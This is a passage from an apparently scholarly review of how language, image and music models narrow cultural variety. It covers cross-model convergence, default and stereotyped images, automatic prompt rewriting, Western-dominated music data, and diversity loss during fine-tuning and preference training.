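Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the model applies American story structures everywhere, and they compare its plots to the Hallmark Channel's formulaic films. However, the recurrence of a plot does not by itself show where the plot comes from. Rettberg and Wigers also point out that developers train models to avoid subjects such as hate and extremism, which are central to many novels. This training could favor gentle stories whatever the country.

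The request itself may have encouraged stories about heritage. A Ghanaian novelist asked for "a Ghanaian story" might also write about village traditions, but the study did not collect human stories written to the same prompt. It tested only one model, and the researchers closely read the stories for only a few countries and sampled those for many others.

### Similarity between models

If different models gave different answers, people could avoid one model's habits by using another. To test whether they do, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended English requests that people had sent to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models.

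Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of models' answers with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On a scale with a maximum of 1, average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For one request, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto. The researchers call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind."

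Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always be more alike than answers to unrelated requests. Jiang and colleagues describe the answers to unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so a score in that range is weak evidence that two models' answers express the same idea.

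Some convergence remained after this correction. Pairs of answers in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers used a river. The other answers varied more than Jiang and colleagues had suggested in describing two main groups, rivers and weavers.

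The river is also an ancient human metaphor, so models might use it no more often than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, compare models with humans on different tasks. According to the paper's earlier version, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), they gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The main comparison used seven models from different developers to avoid including closely related models.

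In one test, people and language models listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. On a scale where 0 means identical, two models' lists differed by 0.46 on average, and two people's by 0.74. Individually, the models' ideas were about as original as the people's. The gap in variety shrank but persisted when the researchers compared only one-word answers, so sentence style doesn't fully explain it. Telling the models to be bold and original raised the average difference between their lists to 0.58.

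The researchers also compared their participants with people who took the tests in person before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variety in both groups. The study is good evidence of narrowing on these tasks, but listing uses for a fork shows little about which cultural forms are missing.

Prompting for variety has mixed effects on other tasks too. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the strongest rewordings cut the most common metaphor's share of classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 percent but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but different models still drew on a shared range of ideas.

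How similar models seem also depends on what researchers compare. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures. On its scale, 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired answers. The models scored 0.91 for overall meaning, 0.34 for one measure of shared wording, and 0.12 for how they opened their replies.

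Burtch found the opposite in programming contests, perhaps because contestants could choose their own approach, whereas the requests in Qiu and colleagues' study left most of the content to the models.

Qiu and colleagues also compared successive releases from five model families between 2024 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 within-model measures that changed significantly, and answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 between-model measures that did. Users may therefore get less variety than before from asking the same model repeatedly, but more from switching between models, especially in wording and presentation.

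## Audits of image models and music models

Audits of image and music models examine what a model supplies by default and whether it can produce a minority form when a user asks for one. Defaults matter because prompts often leave out details that the output must include. A story can mention a wedding without describing anyone's clothes, but an image has to show what the couple is wearing, so the model supplies the clothes if the prompt doesn't specify them. Likewise, people who ask for a love song rarely specify its tuning or rhythm.

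### Pictures with no country named

Researchers identify which country an image model defaults to by generating pictures of the same subjects with and without a country in the prompt, then checking which country's pictures most resemble the ones made without a country. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) describes such a test of five open models, covering China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. The prompts named 36 subjects, such as a house, a snack or a bride and groom, and specified a traditional version, a modern version or neither.

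The researchers converted each picture into an embedding that represents its appearance, then grouped each model's pictures into clusters. Two countries count as similar if their pictures fall into the clusters in similar proportions. For example, splits of 50–30–20 and 50–20–30 among three clusters have a similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. Splits of 80–10–10 and 10–10–80 would score below 0.4.

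On average, the pictures with no country named were closest to the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892. This was the highest score of any pair, slightly above China and South Korea at 0.888, with Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The similarity between the Chinese and South Korean pictures also suggests that the models blur the differences between neighboring countries.

The results were similar across models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image. As with the values of language models, the default does not seem to depend on where the developer is based. But the test can only identify the closest of the countries it includes, and none of them are European, so it cannot distinguish an American default from a more general Western one.

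In all five models, pictures generated for the United States or with no country specified were also closer to modern examples than to traditional ones. Pictures for most other countries were not clearly closer to either.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports defaults in newer commercial models too. When the prompt did not describe anyone's appearance, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly produced white, light-skinned people. This result concerns skin color rather than a cultural form, but it shows that these models can default heavily to one option when users leave a detail open.

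Image models that follow prompts more closely can still produce more stereotyped pictures. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) compares four models on 1,831 neutral prompts and rates how stereotyped their pictures are from 0 to 5. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6 percent of its pictures, compared with 77.9 percent for the older Stable Diffusion 3. Yet GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype score of the four, 3.49, while Stable Diffusion 3 scored 3.22. Google's Nano Banana 2 had the lowest score, 3.16, but it returned no picture for 21 percent of the requests, mostly ones about race, religion or professions.

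*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google. Their comics and storyboards were more biased than their photos, and their images were more biased for Korean prompts than for English ones. A comic may leave more room for stereotypes because the model has to invent several scenes instead of one.

### Repeated editing

Users can try to correct a default by asking for changes to the picture. *Exposing Blindspots* tested this by giving each model the same instruction five times in a row, for instance to make the picture represent traditional clothing in Nigeria. Every instruction named the country again, unlike in the loops between images and captions.

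Seventeen experts rated pictures of their own countries on image quality and cultural representation, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They also calculated CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. The table shows the average change over five edits across the five models.

| Country | Change in CLIPScore | Change in human score |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.4% | −50% |
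| India | +0.5% | −20% |
| Kenya | +0.4% | −17% |
| Nigeria | +1.6% | −55% |
| South Korea | +0.6% | −47% |
| United States | +1.0% | −54% |

A developer who looked only at CLIPScore would conclude that the edits had done no harm. The American pictures lost about as much as the Nigerian ones, so the decline isn't simply a drift toward American culture. The human score combines two ratings, so it can't separate cultural loss from distortion or blur. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium lost only about 3 percent on average, but it changed the pictures the least.

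Another test gives a better idea of how cultural detail goes missing. The researchers asked two of the editing models to transform a picture into the style of another country, such as Nigeria or China. The models often changed the colors or added symbols but left the clothes, buildings and signs much as they were. They also tended to turn pictures into drawings or paintings for countries other than the United States, while American versions stayed photorealistic. The researchers judged these pictures by eye, so the test shows a pattern but not how common it is.

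### Stated and unstated expectations

*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) measured how often image models meet people's stated and unstated cultural expectations. For example, the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but people who know such weddings expect to see both.

The researchers started with descriptions of customs in ten countries from Cultural Atlas, an educational website, and used GPT-4o to turn them into prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates. People who knew the culture checked the prompts, and 983 remained. Four models produced 3,637 pictures from them. Google's Imagen 3 blocked 290 prompts, mainly because of a policy against depicting children, which excludes many scenes of family life.

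Three people from the country in question scored how well each picture matched the prompt, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1. Forty-four percent of the scores were below 1. Of these lower scores, 68 percent involved something the prompt stated, 49 percent involved something it left unstated, and some involved both. Stated expectations were therefore a problem in about 30 percent of all scores, and unstated ones in about 22 percent.

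OpenAI's GPT-Image had the highest average rating (0.85), followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and Flux (0.63). For the two weaker models, the largest share of errors involved details stated in the prompt, while GPT-Image's errors were split about evenly between stated and unstated details. As models become better at following instructions, a larger share of their remaining errors may involve details users did not think to mention.

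The kind of failure also differed between countries. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly pointed out missing rituals, clothing or settings that the prompt had not mentioned. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments were about details that the prompt had stated. Raters in Europe and South America also struggled to find anything specific to their country in the pictures. Imagen 3's pictures of Asian countries formed distinct clusters, whereas its pictures of other regions overlapped. A model can therefore exaggerate one country's distinctive features and omit another's.

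Developers often use automatic scores in place of human raters. In Nayak and colleagues' tests, the best automatic score for how well a picture matched its prompt had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human ratings. The correlation between human raters was also low, at 0.38. For the overall rating, the figures were 0.31 and 0.42. Disagreement between raters therefore explains part of the weak match, and a perfect correlation is not a realistic standard.

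The reasons behind automatic scores may be a bigger problem than the scores themselves. VIEScore, one of the best automatic methods, has a language model explain its rating. When other language models compared these explanations with human raters' comments, they gave the match an average of 2.2 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the human raters' instructions raised this average to 2.4 and its correlation with their ratings from 0.30 to 0.32. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) instead trains a scoring model to check for unstated cultural expectations.

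Adding the unstated details to prompts might also improve the pictures. Nayak and colleagues had Gemini expand each country's 20 lowest-rated prompts with objects, family members, settings and moods. The average VIEScore rating for Flux's pictures rose from 7.3 to 8.4. This is promising, but no people rated the new pictures, and VIEScore matches human judgment only loosely.

### Automatic prompt revision

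Many commercial image services use a language model to add details to a prompt or translate it before generating a picture. Users usually cannot turn this step off or see the rewritten prompt. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) examined this step separately from the image model.

One audit tested DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5 with 280 short descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a living room." It used each description once in English without naming a country, and again for 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italian with Italy. The models' rewritten versions of these prompts often contained tourist clichés. DALL-E 3 turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. "A person doing sports in Egypt" became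 a runner by the Nile with pyramids in the background.

The researchers first measured how much each rewritten prompt differed in meaning from the rewritten version of the same description without a country, with 0 meaning no difference. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland had some of the highest scores, up to 0.47. A high score is not necessarily bad, since a prompt about Finland should differ from one that names no country, but the low American score shows that the United States is closest to the default. Translation may explain some of the difference, since most of the other countries' prompts were not in English.

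A second measure, the flattening score, captures whether a system adds the same few words whatever the subject. It averages two shares:

flattening = (share of added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place + share of prompts containing any of its ten most distinctive words) / 2

If 20 percent of the added vocabulary is distinctive and 90 percent of the prompts contain at least one of the top ten words, the score is 0.55. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Their ten most distinctive words, such as "snow," "alpine" and "chalet," appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the prompts, including those about politics and advertising. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

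Flattening of this kind therefore also affects some wealthy Western countries. The exact ranking, however, depends on the formula. It takes a simple average of two parts, so a very high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. This raises the rank of places with a few words that appear everywhere. A formula that required both scores to be high might rank Switzerland and Finland lower.

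These measures show that the rewritten prompts contain stereotypes, but not that they cause stereotyped pictures. To test whether they do, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. They had another model describe the pictures and calculated the flattening score from the descriptions. Rewriting raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux 2 Dev.

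Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only after the prompts were rewritten, as did pubs and cobblestones for the British ones. The image models added bindis and dhotis to the Indian pictures even with the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Rewriting therefore causes some of the stereotyping, but not all of it. The main experiment covered four English-speaking settings, and a smaller one on Switzerland gave a similar result.

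The expansion that raised VIEScore's ratings also used a language model to fill in what the user had left out, so adding details is not harmful in itself. The effect depends on whether the details belong in the scene, as a priest does at a Hindu wedding, or merely signal the country, as a koala does beside an Australian politician.

The systems also differed in which prompts they rejected, and by this measure the newer ones omit less. In January 2025, DALL-E 3 rejected 72 percent of the political prompts for China and 66 percent of those for Taiwan, but fewer than 17 percent of those for English-speaking countries. By spring 2026, GPT-Image 1.5 rejected at most 20 percent of the prompts on any subject, with no large differences between places, and Imagen 4 rejected none.

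### What community evaluators saw

Urman and colleagues did not define what a good picture of Finland or Egypt should contain, arguing that the people who live there should decide. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) asked such people. Members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators rated 312 pictures of their own countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Each group then discussed the results.

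The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. Pictures of birthday parties were especially bad. The Irish ones had leprechaun hats and shamrocks, which are associated with St. Patrick's Day. Mexican evaluators saw Day of the Dead decorations, which they traced to the Pixar film *Coco*. Ugandans objected to grass-thatched huts and rural poverty, which appeared even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala.

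Some errors were visible only to people who knew a culture well. Evaluators from Kazakhstan noticed clothes that mixed Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian elements. In the Swiss group, the only German speaker marked down a picture with Bavarian lederhosen, but the French speakers did not notice the mistake. Auditors who recruit raters by nationality could miss such confusions between neighboring regions.

Stereotypes also bothered some evaluators more than others. The Swiss evaluators called all the pictures they rated stereotyped but none demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealized image to tourists. Ugandan evaluators found 60 percent of theirs demeaning, and one worried that such pictures would keep tourists away.

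The share of stereotyped pictures is much higher in Kiden and colleagues' study than in Nayak and colleagues', where it ranged from 10 to 16 percent depending on the model. The two studies used different prompts and models, but how people judged the pictures probably matters too. Kiden and colleagues' evaluators saw three versions of each picture, while Nayak and colleagues' raters saw only one. A single picture of a Mexican party with paper decorations may look fine, and the stereotype becomes obvious only when every picture has them. However, the groups were small, and the researchers were among the raters.

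### Music that note formats leave out

An image file can show any garment or building because its pixels can take any color. Some music formats are more restrictive. An audio file records sound, but symbolic formats such as MIDI, a standard for electronic instruments, list the notes to play. MIDI identifies each note by a whole number. Middle C is 60, the next piano key up is 61, and twelve of these equal steps, called semitones, make an octave.

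Many musical traditions use pitches between these steps. Musicians measure intervals in cents, with 100 to a semitone. Some maqamat, the melodic modes of Arabic music, contain intervals of about 150 cents. An interval of that size above middle C would end at 61.5, which is not a MIDI note. Rounding to 61 or 62 turns the interval into an ordinary Western one. MIDI files can include separate instructions to bend a pitch, but a model whose vocabulary contains only note numbers can't produce those instructions.

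Rhythm can cause a similar problem. Many symbolic models place notes on a grid that divides each beat into equal parts. The slow opening of a North Indian classical performance has no regular beat, so these models have to impose one. *Who Gets Heard?* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) also mentions that MIDI is poor at handling heterophony, in which musicians perform different versions of the same melody at once. This position paper draws on interviews with researchers and music professionals.

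Researchers' tests can hide these losses. *CMI-Bench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models understand recorded music. In one task, models identify the key of a piece, choosing only from the 24 major and minor keys of Western music. In another, they transcribe a melody, and a pitch counts as correct if it is within 50 cents of the reference pitch. Rounding a pitch to the nearest semitone never moves it by more than 50 cents, so a model could remove nearly every microtone from a melody and still get full marks for pitch.

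These limits do not apply in the same way to services such as Suno and Udio, which generate recordings from text descriptions. A recording contains whatever pitches the musicians sang or played, so a model trained on recordings could in principle learn any tuning. In practice, what it learns depends on the recordings in its training data and their labels. Labels such as "world" or "ethnic" make very different traditions hard to tell apart, while Western electronic music has labels as specific as "melodic house."

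### A count of music datasets

In 2024, Western music dominated public music datasets and the research built on them. *Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) examined 152 papers that introduced music datasets totaling over a million hours. About 86 percent of the hours that could be classified came from the Global North. Pop made up 20.7 percent, rock 17 percent and classical music 13.5 percent.

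They also reviewed 244 papers on generating music. Only 6.1 percent had a first author at an institution in South Asia, the Middle East, Central Asia, Africa, Latin America or Oceania. About 51 percent used symbolic formats, so the limits of MIDI affected much of the field at the time.

Mehta and colleagues give examples of the likely consequences, such as a request for an Indian raga that produces a Western pop melody played on a sitar. A raga is a melodic framework that governs which notes a musician uses and how to move between them, so playing a melody on a sitar does not make it a raga. The study did not measure how often such failures occur. Its figures also describe public research data, while companies such as Udio keep their training data secret.

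### Measuring distance from a genre

Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tested the commercial services Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion. They collected information about 9,300 artists from 79 countries, had Gemini write a style description and lyrics for each, and used these to generate about 73,000 songs. They then compared the generated songs with about 93,000 real tracks by the same artists.

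They used three audio models to convert every track into an embedding and then measured the distance between sets of tracks. One of their two measures, Fréchet Audio Distance, compares both the average and the spread of each set. With only one feature, the formula would be

distance = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the feature averages 6 in real ghazals, a form of sung poetry popular in South Asia, with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 in real pop songs, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If generated ghazals average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, their distance is 2.5 from real ghazals and 0.25 from real pop songs. The actual measure compares hundreds of features at once and accounts for how they vary together. The second measure, Kernel Audio Distance, does not assume that the features follow a bell curve.

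Music generated by all four services was further from real music from Africa, Southern Asia and Western Asia than from real North American music. For example, Suno's Kernel Audio Distance, computed with one of the audio models, was 10.2 for North America and 19.7 for sub-Saharan Africa.

Region was not the only factor. The services did almost as well on K-pop and southern hip hop, which have large international audiences, as on mainstream genres, but they did poorly on Australian pub rock. They also did worse on opera and classical music than on modern styles. A genre from a rich country can therefore be a minority form for a music model, while models can do well on genres from outside the English-speaking world if enough recordings are available.

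A large distance between generated tracks and real music of the same genre does not by itself show flattening, because the tracks could differ from their genre without resembling a dominant style. Solak and colleagues therefore checked whether generated tracks in the six regional genres with the worst scores were closer to real pop and rock than to real music of their own genre. Mureka's tracks were closer to pop and rock in five of the six genres. Suno's ghazals and operas were closer to real pop than to real ghazals and operas.

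This is the most direct evidence that music models pull minority forms toward dominant ones, but it has several possible explanations. An artist's style description could list both ghazal and pop, which would encourage the model to mix them. The comparison partly accounts for this because the real tracks came from the same artists. Sound quality is harder to rule out. If many of the real ghazals and operas are old or live recordings, a clean studio sound could bring the generated versions closer to pop even if the melodies were right. The six genres were also the worst cases, so they don't represent regional music as a whole.

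Listeners have confirmed the effect only for selected examples. The researchers used the embeddings to find generated tracks that were close to mainstream songs, then published cases in which listeners agreed that the track sounded more like the mainstream song than like the original artist's style. These cases show that such tracks exist and that people can hear the difference, but not how common the tracks are. The researchers also do not report how many people listened or whether they knew the genres well. A stronger test would ask people who know ghazals to judge a random sample without telling them which tracks were generated.

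The audit is also dated. It tested Suno version 4, and the service had reached version 5.5 by April 2026, according to *From Prompting to Describing* (2026). Later versions may handle regional genres better or worse.

Some models seem to answer questions about minority traditions better than they used to, but that is a different skill from making music in those traditions. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (Kader and Sazzad, 2026) tested 33 language models on 504 questions about ragas, notation and cultural background. The strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 85 to 90 percent correctly, while most open models answered 23 to 40 percent correctly. The music the models wrote could have a valid structure without being faithful to the style.

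Musicians from these traditions may also want something other than a convincing imitation. *The Moving Drone* (2026), which grew out of one author's practice of North Indian classical music, criticizes standard tests for rewarding realism and sound quality while leaving little room for music rooted in a particular community.

### When a better prompt helps

Users can often correct an image model's default by asking for what they want, as long as the model has learned it. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CuRe* by adding information to prompts one step at a time. When they asked for "banku," a Ghanaian food, the model produced a picture of a bank. When they added "Ghana," it produced a picture of a man. The picture showed something similar to banku only after they added that it is a type of dumpling, and even then Ghanaians saw a generic dumpling rather than banku.

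For other objects, more information made little difference. DALL-E 3's pictures of a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, did not look like pottery, and a longer description did not fix them, although it did help with a Greek amphora.

Rege and colleagues measured this by comparing pictures made from an object's name alone with those made from its category. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 and banku scored 0.49. A low score suggests that the model has not connected the name with the right kind of thing, so users would have to describe the object themselves.

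Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops had similar experiences. A request for a "standard breakfast" produced bacon and eggs, and it took several attempts to get a breakfast from northeastern India. Canjeero, a Somali flatbread, came out as an Indian chapati or an Ethiopian injera. A participant from Myanmar had given detailed descriptions to almost every image service and never got a picture that looked Rohingya to him. Another participant suggested that a model should indicate when it has too little information about a community instead of drawing something else.

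Image models thus fail in both ways, but many of their failures are defaults or missing details that a more specific prompt can improve. People whose culture is furthest from the default therefore have to write longer prompts and check the results more carefully.

In music, a better prompt seems less likely to help. The prompts in Solak and colleagues' audit already described the style, so vague prompts don't fully explain why Suno's ghazals sounded like pop. Users could add more detail, but it is hard to describe in words how a singer should slide from one note to the next. A symbolic model with only twelve notes to the octave cannot produce an interval of 150 cents, whatever the prompt.

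For models that generate recordings, it remains unclear whether they haven't learned a minority form or prompts fail to elicit it. A music model might have learned more about ghazals than the word "ghazal" elicits, as with GPT-4o and Japanese pumpkins. Researchers could test this by giving the model a short recording of a ghazal to continue. If the continuation stayed close to real ghazals, the model would have learned the form but linked it weakly to its name.

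## Comparisons across training stages: where the narrowing enters

When a finished model rarely produces a minority form, the cause may be that its pretraining data contained few examples, or that later training made the form rarer. Researchers can't tell these causes apart by auditing only the finished model. They can if developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage of training, by giving every copy the same requests and seeing at which stage the outputs become less varied.

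The base model is the copy saved after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes next, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Preference training follows, and its common methods include RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model using pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on tasks a program can check, such as math problems.

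### Variety at each stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each request and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version was trained on step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version was trained to answer directly, using examples from a wider range of sources. A third group skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of answers, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

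| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, and its broader examples restored some of the variety that Think had lost. DPO then removed much of the remaining variety. The same method can therefore remove more or less variety depending on the examples a model has already learned from. Models that skipped the first two stages preserved variety but were worse assistants. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school math problems on the first try, compared with 93 percent for Think.

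Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83 percent remained on a test of following formatting instructions. On one set of conversations about contested questions, which have no answer key, Think lost 78 percent of its variety. In creative writing, both Think and Instruct lost about 63 percent, although a judge model chose their stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. Think's stories used more varied wording than the base model's, but their content was more alike, so a count of distinct phrases would have missed the narrowing.

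Fine-tuning can also introduce a dominant form of its own. Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's later training data (cited in Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*).

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model that was asked to continue poems. The base model scored 45.4 percent for variety, where 100 percent is the maximum. The score fell to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO. More than two-thirds of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had learned from any comparison between answers, so raters' preferences can explain only part of it.

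### Typicality bias

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters therefore prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers, which they call typicality bias. They represent it by adding a term to the reward:

reward = usefulness + α × log(probability under the starting model)

A higher α (alpha) means a stronger preference for typical text. Preference training raises the expected reward but also charges a penalty, with strength β (beta), for moving away from the starting model. A known result gives the best possible outcome under this trade-off: each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). The typicality term in the reward contributes a factor of (starting probability)^(α/β), so the whole expression becomes

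new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(usefulness/β)

For equally useful answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out, leaving the conformity exponent from cultural evolution, f = 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a form with a 10 percent share falls to about 1.2 percent because its odds go from 1:9 to 1:81. The share would fall to 3.6 percent if α were half of β, and to 0.14 percent if α were twice β.

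A model can therefore overproduce the majority form even at a temperature of 1. If users also lower the temperature to 0.5, the two exponents multiply to 4, which reduces a form that started at 10 percent to about 0.015 percent. Raters can counteract the bias by finding the minority form more useful, but with α equal to β, they would have to rate it higher by about 2.2 times β just to keep it at 10 percent.

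As with temperature, the arithmetic is exact only for a choice between two complete answers, and the bias could favor a dialect form when the request is in that dialect.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings, then calculated each answer's probability under two base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. For each standard deviation of difference in typicality, the odds that raters found the more typical answer more helpful rose by 42 to 47 percent, enough to turn an even chance into about a 59 percent chance.

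Raters in four other preference datasets also chose the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the answers were not matched for correctness, and in one dataset the rater was GPT-4. Even in HelpSteer, the more typical answer may have been clearer as well as more familiar.

The estimates of α also can't go directly into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. If β were 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and an answer with a 10 percent probability would fall to about 9 percent instead of almost zero. The data give much stronger evidence for the bias than for any particular amount of sharpening.

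Narrowing can also occur without biased raters. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that when the penalty for leaving the base model (weighted by β) is small enough, a gain in valid answers outweighs closeness to that model. If the model cannot represent the ideal mixture of valid answers, training tends to settle on a narrow set that is reliably valid. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, where models settle on a few of several answers that earn about the same reward. A model that always gives the same one of two equally rewarded answers scores as well as one that alternates between them. This collapse is not inevitable, since the Olmo 3 models trained only with reinforcement learning kept most of their variety without any penalty for leaving the base model.

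### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a way around the narrowing that requires no retraining. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. A model's most typical response to the first request is the most typical joke, but a typical list of jokes should be varied.

Asking a model for several responses with their probabilities raised variety in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level that ordinary requests produced. In the poem test on Tulu 3, this method kept about 67 percent of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24 percent for ordinary requests. When asked for US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave percentages close to the states' shares in a sample of pretraining text, while ordinary requests mostly produced California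 and Texas. Matching pretraining text would not help a cultural form that was already rare in that text.

Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for ordinary requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, where the corresponding ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it added little or no benefit on simple questions with many correct answers. In 50 attempts, GPT-4o covered 90 percent of the correct answers when asked to list them all and 84 percent when a similar prompt also asked for probabilities.

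Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested the idea on the names of fictional characters, which language models repeat far more often than human writers do. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. When a model wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities, the chance that two characters shared a name fell by 89 percent on average. Banning the overused names only moved the repetition to other names, and more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries. The drop in repetition is a clear gain in variety, but it doesn't show whether names from minority communities became more common.

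### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Asking for several answers at once helps because a tuned model can often describe a range of answers that it does not produce when asked repeatedly for one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 percent of trials. When they told it to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, it answered A every time, although it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution.

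Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. For some instructions, GPT-4o favored one option so strongly that restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but users could set it no higher than 2.

Comparisons with base models suggest that the narrowing comes mainly from training after pretraining. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target distribution. For OLMo 2, the average error rose from 24 percent in the base model to 32 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 41 percent after DPO and 44 percent after reinforcement learning. A Mistral model tuned without RLHF also had a higher error than its base model, so preference training is not the only cause. Extra training in general does not explain the increase either, because Qwen2.5's error fell from 20 percent in the base model to 17 percent after much more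 pretraining, mostly for coding, but was 54 percent in the version tuned to follow instructions.

All three base models that Jang and colleagues compared already did poorly on distributions with five unequal options, and tuning made this weakness worse.

Opinion surveys are a more informative test, because repeating percentages from the prompt is easy. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer 100 Pew Research Center survey questions as 100 different Americans. The combined answers had an error of 46 percent. When the researchers instead used a single request to estimate the percentages for the whole population, the error fell to 22 percent. In a separate check, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 attempts for 57 percent of the person-question pairs. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question lowered the error of the individual answers to 36 percent.

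This gap matters for distributional pluralism, which requires a model's answers to match a population's proportions. A model might correctly report that a fifth of a population holds some view and still never express that view when asked for one opinion at a time. However, such a description can only draw on what the model has learned, and nobody can check it for a population that hasn't been surveyed.

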